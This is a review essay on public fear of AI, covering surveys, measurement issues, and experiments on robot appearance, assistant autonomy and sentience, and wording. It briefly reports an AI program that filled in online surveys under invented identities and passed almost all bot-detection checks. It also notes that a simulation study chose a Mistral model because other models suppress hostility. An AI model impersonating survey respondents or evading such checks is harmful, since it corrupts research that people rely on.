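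Countries compare differently when surveys ask about particular uses of AI. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Mengchen Dong and colleagues asked 500 people in each country how much they would fear AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. In nearly every country, AI judges were the most feared and AI journalists were among the least. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. India's result is compatible with Ipsos's finding of excitement across Asia, even though the two seem at odds, because a person can welcome AI in general and still dread having one decide whether they go to prison.

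Dong and colleagues also asked which human traits each occupation needs, such as warmth, fairness and imagination, and how far AI could ever have them. People feared AI more in jobs where they saw a bigger gap between the traits needed and the traits AI could have. For example, people who think a nurse must be warm, and that a machine cannot be, tend to fear an AI nurse. Differences in these beliefs also helped predict how fear of AI in each job varied between countries. This is a correlation, so the gap may create the fear, or people who are already afraid may rate AI's abilities lower. The pattern fits poorly with the idea that distinctiveness threat causes most fear of AI, since people would then be most uneasy where AI best matches human traits.

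### How researchers measure threat

A single poll question is the cheapest way to measure public fear of AI. Pollsters can repeat it for years and compare the answers, which is how Pew traced the rise in concern. But one question can combine several different fears. The 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast may include a translator who has lost clients, a parent worried about homework and a reader of Geoffrey Hinton, and the percentage doesn't separate their concerns.

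In Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence*, people who were more concerned than excited about AI explained why in their own words. They answered in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. About a fifth mentioned the loss of jobs, the most common reason, and fewer than one in ten wrote that AI might become too powerful. The gap between that small share and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show that fear for human survival has multiplied, because Quinnipiac asked about survival directly and Pew left people to bring it up themselves. People who leave a fear out of a short answer may still have it.

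Psychologists prefer scales, which average the answers to several related items so that one misread question matters less. The best known in this field is the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues published in Japan in 2006. People rate 14 statements from 1 to 5, in three groups that cover interacting with robots, the social influence of robots, and emotions in interactions with robots. Kimon Kieslich, Marco Lünich and Frank Marcinkowski (2021) developed a newer scale, the Threats of Artificial Intelligence scale. They argued that people may not find all AI equally threatening, so they asked separately about systems that recognise things, predict, recommend and decide. They tried the scale on 891 people, asking about AI in medical treatment, job recruitment and loans.

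Neither team built its scale around the types of threat that theories of group conflict distinguish. Sorting the items by these types shows that researchers cover some types more than others.

| Item | Source | Type of threat |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | Realistic |
| How threatening is AI that decides on a loan, a job or a treatment? (paraphrased) | Threats of Artificial Intelligence scale | Realistic |
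| "I feel that in the future society will be dominated by robots" | Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale | Realistic |
| "I am concerned that robots would be a bad influence on children" | Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale | Symbolic |
| AI will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed" | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Symbolic |
| "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions" | Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale | Probably distinctiveness |
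| AI will make it too difficult to say what is human | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Distinctiveness |

The three robot statements in the table all belong to the "social influence" group, so a researcher who reports only that group's average combines three kinds of threat. The item on emotions is also ambiguous, because one person may dislike the idea of a robot sharing a human trait, while another may think a robot with a temper would be dangerous.

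### The AIMS survey

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is the longest-running survey on sentient machines. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies which beings people give moral consideration to, runs it in the United States. Anthis and colleagues drew their figures for 2021 and 2023 from it. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes the method. The polling company Ipsos filled quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the census. The questionnaire defined sentience for respondents. The researchers registered predictions before collecting the data, and they found more moral consideration for sentient AI than they had expected.

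The survey's index of perceived threat has three items, which state that robots and AIs "may be harmful" to the respondent personally, to people in the USA, and to future generations. The researchers adapted them from work on environmental threats. People respond on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and "no opinion" is scored as 4. The items cover whom AI may harm but not how, so a person who fears unemployment and a person who fears the decay of family life can give identical answers. In 2021 respondents saw more danger to the country and to future generations than to themselves, the same gap that appears in polls on jobs.

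A separate item measures support for a ban with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in ...". It does not strictly measure fear, because a person might want the ban either to protect people from sentient machines or to protect the machines themselves from people.

| Survey | Dates | People | Support for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main survey, 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 58% |
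| Main survey, 2023 | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 62% |
| Supplement, 2023 | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 69% |
| Main survey, 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 66% |
| Prolific comparison, 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,510 | 57% |

These percentages exclude everyone who answered "no opinion" and count "somewhat agree" as support. In 2021, an average of 15% gave no opinion across this item and two others, on bans of AI-enhanced humans and of robot-human hybrids. If the share for this item was close to that average, about 49% of all respondents, just short of a majority, supported a ban on sentient AI that year, compared with 58% of those who gave an opinion.

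Public opinion about AI changed less between 2021 and 2023 than one might expect after the release of ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 items and indices and found statistically significant changes in nine. Perceived threat was one of the nine and rose, as did the impression that existing AI can think analytically. Support for a ban on sentient AI rose by about four points, a change that could be due to chance.

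Support for a ban rose another four points in the 2024 survey, to 66%, up from 58% in 2021. Weighting makes a sample less precise, because some people's answers count for more than others', and the effective sample size accounts for this loss. It was 942 in 2021 and 1,023 in 2024. With samples of that size, the rise since 2021 is about 3.7 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical difference that chance alone would produce between two such samples. A difference of more than 2 standard errors is unlikely to be luck. Neither increase is convincing alone, but over the whole period support very probably grew among the kind of people the survey reaches. In *2025 End of Year Summary*, Pauketat (2026) mentions a further wave and a supplement in 2025 but gives no results.

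### Two figures for 2023

Writers who cite AIMS for 2023 sometimes report 62% support for a ban on sentient AI and sometimes 69%, because the numbers come from two questionnaires that worded the ban identically but surrounded it with different questions. In the main survey, the other questions are moral ones, such as whether sentient AI deserves respect and whether torturing it is wrong. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis framed the supplement, described in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (2023), around risk. Its respondents also considered whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, whether humanity could control powerful systems and how governments should regulate developers.

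The seven-point gap is roughly 3.5 standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. Thinking about extinction may well make people more willing to support bans. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two questionnaires, and the supplement ran later. On 30 May 2023, while the supplement was running or about to start, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. The supplement's respondents also gave slightly more worried answers about extinction than YouGov had recorded in April with an identical question, but either the news or the questionnaire could explain that difference.

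The main survey is better for tracking change, because its questions and their setting stayed almost the same from 2021 to 2023. Neither number is a better measure of the level of support than the other, because voters in a real referendum would hear arguments about both danger and cruelty before deciding.

### Two samples in 2024

Many researchers recruit through Prolific, a website where people take studies for money. It is fast and cheap, and its "Representative Sample" option sets quotas for age, sex and race or ethnicity. In late 2024 the AIMS team gave the same survey to an Ipsos sample and to a Prolific sample recruited with that option. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the two samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. Support for the ban on sentient AI was 66% in the Ipsos sample and 57% in the Prolific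 sample.

With effective samples of 1,023 and 1,269, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 1,023 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 1,269) ≈ 0.020

so the gap of 0.09 is about 4.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large in either direction about once in 100,000 tries. The true figure is a little less extreme because the percentages omit people with no opinion. If 15% of each sample had none, as in 2021, the gap would be about 4.1 standard errors, and chance would still be a hopeless explanation.

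The Prolific sample differed from the Ipsos sample in ways that might explain the gap in attitudes. Its members were more educated and more liberal, and 36% were non-religious, compared with 22% of the Ipsos sample. More of them had talked with a robot or AI (64%, compared with 29%), and fewer had no experience of AI at all (16%, compared with 48%). If these differences explained the gap, researchers could correct for them by giving more weight to the Prolific members who resemble everyone else.

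Pauketat and colleagues tested this with a method that estimates how much of a gap between two groups would disappear if the groups had the same make-up. They applied it to an index that averages the item about sentient AI with the two on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, not to the sentient AI item alone. The Ipsos sample averaged 4.82 on this index and the Prolific sample 4.51. Demographics, including experience with AI, accounted for 7.6% of the difference, or about 0.02 of the 0.31 points.

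Ipsos respondents reported more perceived threat than Prolific respondents, with averages of 4.72 and 4.47, both between the midpoint and "somewhat agree". Judging by their characteristics, the Prolific respondents should have felt about 0.1 points more threatened than the Ipsos ones, so adjusting for those characteristics widens the gap instead of narrowing it. The gap must come from some difference between the samples that the researchers did not measure.

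The Ipsos sample resembles the population in more ways than the Prolific sample does, but its figure is not necessarily the right one. Recruiters filled the Ipsos sample from commercial panels, including Ipsos's own i-Say, that people also join voluntarily, and matching the census on six characteristics does not make volunteers typical in others. Roser left such polls out of his comparison. He cites a poll of volunteers in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% of that age group agreed.

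Another reason for caution is that the Ipsos sample may contain more people who pick high answers whatever the question is, which would make 66% too high. The sample scored higher on all six indices that the researchers compared. Its members felt more threatened by AI and were keener on bans, yet they also attributed more mind to AI, had more moral concern for it and were more willing to campaign for it. In the 2023 supplement, by contrast, people who saw more risk tended to care less about how AI is treated. The data are not enough to tell whether the 66% is inflated in this way.

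This matters for the experiments on fear of AI, many of which use Prolific. Low levels of fear among Prolific participants do not necessarily invalidate an experiment, because both groups of readers come from the same pool. The pool becomes a problem if familiarity with AI changes how people react to the descriptions. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may be untroubled by a story about an independent machine that would unsettle someone who has never used a chatbot.

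### Agreement, indifference and machine-written answers

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, some out of politeness and others because they are hurrying. In a 1999 review, *Survey Research*, the psychologist Jon Krosnick put the average effect at about ten percentage points. Agreement is the fearful or cautious answer on all three AIMS threat items and on the item about banning sentient AI, so this tendency would inflate all four results. Subtracting ten points from support for a ban would leave a small majority in 2024 and a minority in 2021.

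Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge the problem of agreement bias in their report on the 2021 wave. They are somewhat reassured that people also agreed with unflattering statements, such as that AI may be harmful and should be subservient to humans. This shows that respondents were not just being nice about AI, but it does little to rule out agreement bias, because people who say yes to everything would say yes to those statements too. The usual remedy is to include items that a worried person would have to disagree with, or to ask people to choose between two opposite statements. Quinnipiac's question on good and harm offered such a choice, and more people still chose the negative side. The general finding that Americans lean negative is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage who agree that AI is a threat.

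People can also hold an opinion sincerely without giving it much thought. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not name it as one of their top two. Perhaps they feel powerless, think extinction is a long way off, or have more immediate worries, such as paying rent. Many of them may also never have considered the question before and given the answer that came to mind. Opinions of this sort can shift quickly once politicians start to argue about them.

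In 2017, the Sentience Institute found that 47% of American adults supported a ban on slaughterhouses, yet 90% of the Ipsos sample in its 2024 survey of AI attitudes ate meat. Most people who say they would ban slaughterhouses evidently don't plan to give up meat, and some may have been expressing a dislike of cruelty. People who support a ban on sentient AI could likewise be saying that they find the idea disturbing, without having considered what they would lose under a ban.

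The newest problem is that a survey respondent may be an AI program. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one that fills in online surveys under an invented identity. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), he reports that it passed 99.8% of the checks designed to catch bots and careless respondents. Each completed survey cost about five cents, far less than participants are usually paid. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. Westwood showed that such programs can evade detection, but nobody knows how many are already answering surveys.

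Real people also use chatbots to answer surveys. When Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) asked Prolific users, about a third said they had used one to help answer open-ended questions. Machine-written answers were more alike and more positive than the ones people wrote themselves. Researchers who ask what frightens people about AI may therefore be reading chatbot answers that leave out the stranger and angrier fears. The 2021 AIMS answers predate ChatGPT, so comparing them with later years could in principle reveal a change in who or what is answering. Surveys that call random telephone numbers or recruit by post are harder for bots to enter because nobody can volunteer for them, but a panel member who answers online can still paste the question into a chatbot.

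## What makes an AI seem threatening

Researchers test which features of an AI make people feel threatened by changing one feature at a time and measuring perceived threat. How much designers can do about public fear depends on its cause. If a human face or voice frightens people, a company can remove it cheaply. If people are frightened by machines that act on their own, the company would have to remove something its customers pay for. If the fear comes mainly from the news, changing the product may do little to reduce it.

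### Robots that look human

The early experiments used robots. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski et al., 2016) compared two of them, filmed giving the same interview in the same voice. Geminoid HI-2 is an android with skin, hair and clothes, made to look like the engineer who built it. NAO is a humanoid. It has a human shape, but nobody would mistake it for a person. The researchers put each interview into a mock documentary and randomly assigned 311 Americans to watch one of four versions. For each robot, viewers of one version heard that new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while viewers of the other heard only that the robots could do these things.

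Viewers then rated robots in general. Five statements were about realistic threat, such as job loss. Five more were about what the researchers called identity threat (closest to distinctiveness threat), for example that robotics is "threatening to human uniqueness".

| Version | Realistic threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Android, outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Humanoid, outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |
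| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Humanoid, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 |

The android seemed more threatening than NAO, the humanoid, only to viewers who had heard that robots could outperform people. Among them, the effect size was about 0.5 for realistic threat and 0.6 for identity threat. Viewers who saw NAO gave similar ratings whether or not they had heard this, so superior ability alone did not make a robot seem more threatening. This is hard to explain with realistic group conflict theory, because a stronger competitor should be worrying whatever it looks like. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may regard a capable humanoid as a useful machine under human control. But they used only two robots, which may also have differed in how friendly or repulsive they seemed.

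In the same year, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten tested distinctiveness threat more directly in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*. In their first study, 182 Italians each saw photographs of one robot, either mechanical (such as a wheeled vehicle), humanoid or android. They then rated how damaging it seemed, using statements such as "The robot seems to lessen the value of human existence". Androids averaged 3.23 out of 7, humanoids 2.62 and mechanical robots 2.19. In a second study, 51 students rated all three types and also said how much each blurred the boundary between people and machines. They thought androids blurred it most, and this partly explained why they expected more damage from androids.

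Even the androids' average damage score in the first study was below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant mildly disagreed that androids would do damage. The explanation is also weaker than it looks, because one of the three statements used to measure human-like appearance was "I think the robot looks too much like a human". Anyone who agrees with that is already objecting to the robot and is likely to have other objections. The damage score also combined fears about the value of human life with fears of crime and of robots taking control.

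How much of a mind people attributed to the robots did not explain how damaging the robots seemed. A machine's looks may therefore unsettle people even if they think it has no mind. However, *Does the Goal Matter?* reported that how human-like an agent looked affected how anthropomorphic people found it, but reported no such effect on perceived threat. A virtual agent seemed more threatening than a robot on video, although only the robot had a body that could hurt anyone.

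It is hard to identify what makes a human-like AI seem threatening, partly because human-likeness combines several features. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* acknowledges that some of its prompts for imagining a human-like AI also differed from the others in emotion, agency, adaptability and expected performance. When these features vary together, designers cannot tell from differences in people's reactions which ones to remove.

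Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, looked at behaviour instead and found that people saw autonomous robots as a threat to human identity and uniqueness as well as to safety and resources. According to Pauketat and colleagues, describing a robot as autonomous also increased support for halting robotics research. But people tend to infer feelings from autonomy, so either the robots' perceived autonomy or their supposed feelings could have alarmed participants.

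### Autonomy and sentience

Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate autonomy from sentience. They began with three pilot studies to learn what the words mean to non-specialists. In the first, 124 people defined both terms in their own words, and in the second, 100 people ranked capacities by how well they fitted each term. Participants connected autonomy with independence, free will and choosing one's own goals. They connected sentience mainly with emotions, pain and pleasure, but also with self-awareness and free will, so the two ideas overlapped in people's minds before any experiment began. The third pilot tested draft descriptions on 150 people.

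The four main experiments were about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Participants read seven facts about each capacity that the experiment varied, followed by a short story about a cool breeze. The descriptions are paraphrased below.

| Capacity | Corion has it | Corion lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can turn itself on at any time and acts independently. When a breeze cools the room, it turns itself on, abandons its calculations and reads about wind and heat. | It can never turn itself on and does not act independently. When a breeze cools the room, it stays off until someone needs a calculation. |
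| Sentience | It has unlimited senses and a wide range of moods. It takes intense pleasure in the breeze and feels content long afterwards. | It has no senses, moods or emotions. It feels nothing when the breeze cools the room. |

Everyone then read about Corion's working day. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. This may have made readers pity Corion, which could have made it seem less threatening in every version.

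To measure perceived threat, the researchers used three statements about harm like those in the AIMS survey. The statements were about robots and AIs in general and did not mention Corion, so the experiments measured how much reading a page about one machine changed people's opinions of all of them. Participants also rated how much mind, autonomy and sentience Corion had. They gave their views on how people should treat AI, whether fairness applies to it, and whether governments should ban certain advanced developments. One statement about treatment was that damaging a robot without its consent is wrong.

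In Experiment 1, with 254 participants, the researchers varied only autonomy. Readers of the autonomous version rated AI about 0.48 points more harmful on the 7-point scale. The standard deviation was about 1.7, which gives the effect size:

d = 0.48 / 1.7 ≈ 0.28

If the answers follow a bell curve, the chance that a random reader of the autonomous version reports more harm than a random reader of the other version is

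Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.20) ≈ 0.58

where Φ(x) is the share of the curve that lies below x. So this happens about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the description made no difference. The confidence interval is wide and runs from about 51 to 65 times in 100.

The effect is small considering how different the two versions were. Readers rated the independent Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 and the dependent Corion's at 12. This 63-point increase in perceived autonomy raised perceived harm by less than half a point. No company is likely to make a change that drastic. A company that only makes its assistant ask permission before sending an email should expect a smaller effect, if any, on how people see AI.

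Experiment 2, with 256 participants, varied only sentience. The sentient version also raised perceived harm, with an effect size of 0.32, so at this stage feelings looked at least as threatening as independence. But participants who read that Corion had feelings also inferred that it was more autonomous, rating its autonomy about 37 points higher out of 100, even though the description gave no information about whether it acted on its own.

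In Experiments 3 and 4, each participant therefore learned whether Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 3 labelled the two lists of facts "autonomy" and "sentience". Experiment 4 dropped the labels in case participants already understood the words differently.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy on perceived harm | Sentience on perceived harm | Autonomy on moral treatment | Sentience on moral treatment |
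|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not varied | 0.44 | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | 0.32 | not varied | 0.24* |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | 0.02* | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | 0.06* | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The numbers are effect sizes, and an asterisk marks those that miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, whether narrowly or by a wide margin. The effect sizes for Experiments 3 and 4 are calculated from the published test statistics. For sentience and harm, those statistics give the size of the effect but not its direction.

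Once readers knew whether Corion was autonomous, learning that it had feelings no longer clearly made AI seem more harmful. The most likely explanation for the result of Experiment 2 is that people assumed a machine with feelings would also act on its own. An exploratory mediation analysis of Experiment 4 fits this explanation. Sentience raised perceived autonomy, which was associated with more perceived harm, although the analysis cannot establish that perceived autonomy caused the perceived harm.

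There is some evidence that autonomy threatens people and sentience does not, but it is not decisive. In Experiment 4, the largest, the effect on threat was 0.11 for autonomy, which was barely statistically significant, and 0.06 for sentience. Averaging Experiments 3 and 4, weighted by size, gives about 0.15 for autonomy and at most 0.05 for sentience. The gap of 0.10 is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The evidence that sentience has a larger effect than autonomy on moral treatment is similarly uncertain, with averages of 0.32 and 0.24. Both patterns are probably real, but the evidence is not strong enough for a designer to rely heavily on either.

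Pauketat and colleagues also combined all four experiments and found that sentience had a larger average effect (0.90) than autonomy (0.70). This is consistent with the results on threat, because only six of the 42 effects in the combined analysis, which covers seven outcomes, concern perceived harm. Sentience had the larger average effect largely because it changed how much mind people saw in Corion. In Experiment 2, its effect on perceived mind was 2.14. The difference between sentience and autonomy remained when the researchers left out the ratings of Corion's autonomy and sentience, which partly repeated what people had just read.

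Neither autonomy nor sentience consistently increased support for bans. Autonomy had no detectable effect in any experiment, while sentience increased support in Experiment 2, decreased it in Experiment 3 and had no effect in Experiment 4. Yet people who saw more harm in AI were consistently more likely to favour bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. The experiments could not rule out that making AI seem more harmful increases support for bans, because the effect could be too small to detect. If autonomy raises perceived harm by 0.15 and about half of that carries over, support for bans would rise by less than 0.08, which could go undetected even in samples of this size.

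### Why independence might be threatening

An independent machine might do damage that nobody ordered, which is a realistic threat. It might also take away something that people thought only humans had. Pauketat and colleagues point to earlier research in which people felt more threatened by nonhumans with capacities that seem uniquely human, such as autonomy, than by nonhumans with capacities that other animals share. A machine that feels pain may not seem to take much from humanity, because other animals feel pain too.

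*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* measured distinctiveness threat directly. In one experiment, 350 people recruited through Credamo, an online survey platform, read either that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency or that robots were still primitive, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example. Agency here meant the capacity to think and act, including planning and communication, which is broader than autonomy. Those who read about advanced robots agreed more that the line between humans and machines was fading, averaging 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.09 in the other group. The effect size was 0.84, three times the effect of Corion's autonomy on perceived harm. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since the text had in effect told them that machines were becoming more like people.

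The same readers then rated agency as less essential to being human. Social identity theory predicts this, because a group that loses its lead in one respect can protect its self-image by deciding that something else matters more. A chess player who loses to a computer might decide that chess was never a test of intelligence. The readers did not rate feelings as less essential, perhaps because they did not believe that robots had any.

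The paper describes agency as what sets humans apart from animals and feeling as what sets them apart from machines. On this view, a machine with real feelings would threaten human distinctiveness more than one with agency, which is a problem for the idea that feelings threaten people less. The Corion experiments cannot rule this out, because their questions covered only harm. A reader could be dismayed to learn that a machine enjoys a cool breeze and still see no reason to think it dangerous.

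### Wording, labels and warnings

Many critics object to phrases such as "the model thinks" because they make software sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such phrases change what readers believe. They wrote two versions of published articles about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and recommendation systems such as Netflix's. Both versions had the same content, but in one, nobody fully understands how the systems "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers randomly assigned 718 Americans to read seven or eight pages in one style or the other, and questioned them before and after.

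The study did not use a threat scale, but several of its 13 outcomes come close to one, including whether humans may lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. The analysis used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made some. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, how competent AI would be as a teacher.

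Wording may still matter for other judgements. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) found that sentences with the AI as the actor, such as "Gemini can understand", changed whom readers held responsible, though Hou and colleagues found no such effect. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) links saying "we" instead of "I" to seeing AI as more of a threat. This may fit social identity theory, since "we" brings a group to mind.

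To check whether a text could change people's views at all, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 participants articles on the dangers of AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their views on whether AI would replace workers hardly changed, and the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

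This part of the study is weaker than the comparison of wording. It had no control group, so the researchers could compare the 97 people only with their own earlier answers. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, and the second set may have drawn gloomier answers whatever people had read. The result for the question about society is more convincing because the question stayed the same. However, people who see a question again after reading several pages of warnings may guess what the researchers expect.

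Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) provide better evidence, because they randomly assigned 10,800 people across three survey experiments to read different headlines. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms, which already worried them more.

News about what AI systems already do may have a similar effect. In *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, learning about platforms where AI agents talk to one another without direct human involvement led people to see AI as more of an existential threat. The effect was strongest among heavy users of AI.

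Sometimes an AI seems threatening simply because people are told that it made something. Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *When the Source Is Artificial*, showed 138 people, nearly all of them Italian, a nine-second clip of a basketball going into a hoop. Half saw the same flawless footage, attributed either to an AI or to a professional video maker. The other half saw a flawed clip. In the AI version the ball passed impossibly through the rim, and in the human version the picture was shaky and pixelated.

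People who believed that an AI had made their video reported more negative emotions and more identity threat, averaging 4.20 out of 7 on identity threat compared with 3.53 for the other participants. Flaws in the video made no reliable difference, so there was no clear sign that seeing an AI make mistakes reassured people. The label had no clear effect on realistic threat, but the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed an effect as small as Corion's. The researchers also excluded 37 people who gave the wrong answer about who had made the video, and removing people after random assignment can leave groups that differ in more than the label.

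### How the results fit together

A few facts about an imaginary assistant made AI seem more harmful, and an "AI" label on a basketball clip made people feel that human identity was under threat, yet several pages of humanising language had almost no effect. The main reason for this difference is probably that Hou and colleagues changed the style of their articles but kept the facts the same. Readers learn nothing new about what a language model can do from being told that it "thinks", but when they read that Corion drops its work to study the wind, they learn that it may not do as it is told. Viewers also learn a fact from the "AI" label, namely that a machine can now do a camera operator's job.

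People also had no existing opinion of Corion, whereas most Americans already have some opinion of real technology such as chatbots or Netflix's suggestions. Changing a verb is unlikely to shift that opinion.

With 718 readers, the standard error for the wording comparison is about 0.07, so an effect of 0.1, like the effect of autonomy in the largest Corion experiment, would be hard to detect. Humanising language could have an effect that small, and it might affect readers who see it every day more than readers who see it once. The study does show that a single article is unlikely to frighten people just because it uses words like "thinks".

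Effects tend to be larger when researchers ask about identity than when they ask about harm. The android and the AI label both affected identity threat more than realistic threat, and the largest effect was on distinctiveness. This could mean that human-like AI mainly disturbs people's sense of being special. It could also mean that answers to identity questions are easier to influence, because agreeing that boundaries are fading commits a person to less than agreeing that AI will harm their grandchildren.

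The best-supported conclusion for designers is that people's beliefs about what an AI can do affect perceived threat more than the words used to describe it. If so, designers would probably reduce perceived threat more by limiting a system's independence than by changing its publicity. A chatbot's own manner may still matter, because Hou and colleagues tested articles about AI, while Suleyman's proposal concerns how the systems themselves talk. A chatbot that tells a user it is lonely is claiming to have a feeling, which goes further than using a human verb.

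### What imaginary assistants leave out

The researchers told readers, in a list of facts, that Corion did or did not have feelings. Users of real chatbots get no such list, and two people can use the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions. The experiments show how people react to believing that a machine is autonomous or sentient, but not which features of a real product would produce those beliefs.

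Some of the descriptions are also hard to picture. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that people can easily imagine a machine that is autonomous but not sentient, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, while one that feels but cannot act on its own is much stranger. Even the Corion with neither capacity had a name, a boss and colleagues, so no version was simply a tool. The sentient version had "unlimited sensing capacities", which might alarm a reader who worries about surveillance, even one who doesn't care whether machines have feelings.

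Corion's independence also benefits only Corion, which stops doing the calculations it was built for and reads about the weather. In a real product, independence usually benefits the user, as when an assistant rebooks a cancelled flight while its owner is asleep. People may accept some risk for that benefit, and if so, the experiments overstate how much autonomy frightens users. They could equally understate it, because an assistant that books the wrong flight can cost its owner money, a risk readers did not face with Corion.

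Meeting a machine may feel different from reading about one. Ferrari and colleagues mention a study in which 24 people interacted with an android from the Geminoid series, and 45 of their 70 comments included something positive. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people got used to an android's unfamiliar appearance after a few encounters. Fear might fade in the same way as people use AI assistants, or it might grow after one bad experience, and an experiment lasting a few minutes cannot show which. The participants in the Corion experiments came from Prolific, whose members tend to have more experience of AI than the public does, so using AI may already have partly shaped their reactions.

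A company may also make its own product less frightening without changing what people think of AI in general. Readers in the Corion study rated AI in general, and even an extreme description of one assistant changed those ratings only slightly. Someone who trusts the obedient assistant on their phone can still be afraid of the systems they read about in the news.

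## Whether perceived threat causes hostility

The case for studying public fear early depends on the fear causing hostility. Most of the evidence comes from research on groups of people, and most of that research measures attitudes toward a group, which are a poor guide to whether anyone will attack it.

### Evidence from human groups

*Intergroup Threat and Outgroup Attitudes* (Riek, Mania and Gaertner, 2006) is a meta-analysis that pooled 95 samples from earlier studies. People who perceived more threat from an outgroup tended to have more negative attitudes towards it, and this held for five kinds of threat. For some kinds, the strength of the relationship depended on the outgroup's status.

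Makashvili, Vardanashvili and Javakhishvili (2018) cite this result as showing that perceived threat "triggers" prejudice, but the result shows only that the two occur together. Someone who grew up disliking a neighbouring country may readily say that its migrants will take local jobs. Likewise, the link between perceived harm and support for bans in the Corion experiments may exist partly because people who already wanted bans were readier to see harm. Questions about threat and prejudice can also overlap. "Migrants cost taxpayers too much" is both a claim about harm and a complaint, so a researcher who counts it as perceived threat may be measuring dislike a second time.

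Researchers can help establish whether threat or hostility comes first by questioning the same people more than once. If people who feel threatened in January have grown more hostile by June, while people who are hostile in January feel no more threatened by June, then threat probably comes first. But a factory closure in December could have caused both. Experiments that vary the threat itself would rule this out, but they are scarce compared with correlational studies. Sherif's summer camp experiments produced real fights, but he varied competition rather than perceived threat.

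Attitudes and stereotypes also predict behaviour between groups only weakly. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) pooled 217 research reports, covering 36,071 people, and found this for both kinds of measure they examined. Some measures asked people directly, and others were implicit association tests, which infer attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. An increase of one standard deviation on the direct measures went with a change of only 0.11 standard deviations in behaviour, after allowing for the implicit ones.

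An invented example shows how little may be left at the end of the chain. Suppose that one standard deviation more perceived threat makes attitudes half a standard deviation more negative. If attitudes were the only route from threat to behaviour, the expected change in behaviour would be

0.5 × 0.11 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

which is tiny. Threat could also affect behaviour by a more direct route, as it would if a frightened person lashed out at someone they had never disliked.

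### A simulated town

Ethical limits restrict experiments that expose people to threat, so Abdurahman and colleagues used software instead. They built a virtual town of 25 agents, characters whose plans, conversations and memories come from a language model. Each agent had its own personality and belonged to one of two groups with no history, much like the groups in Tajfel's experiments. The researchers used a Mistral model because better-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude, suppress hostility.

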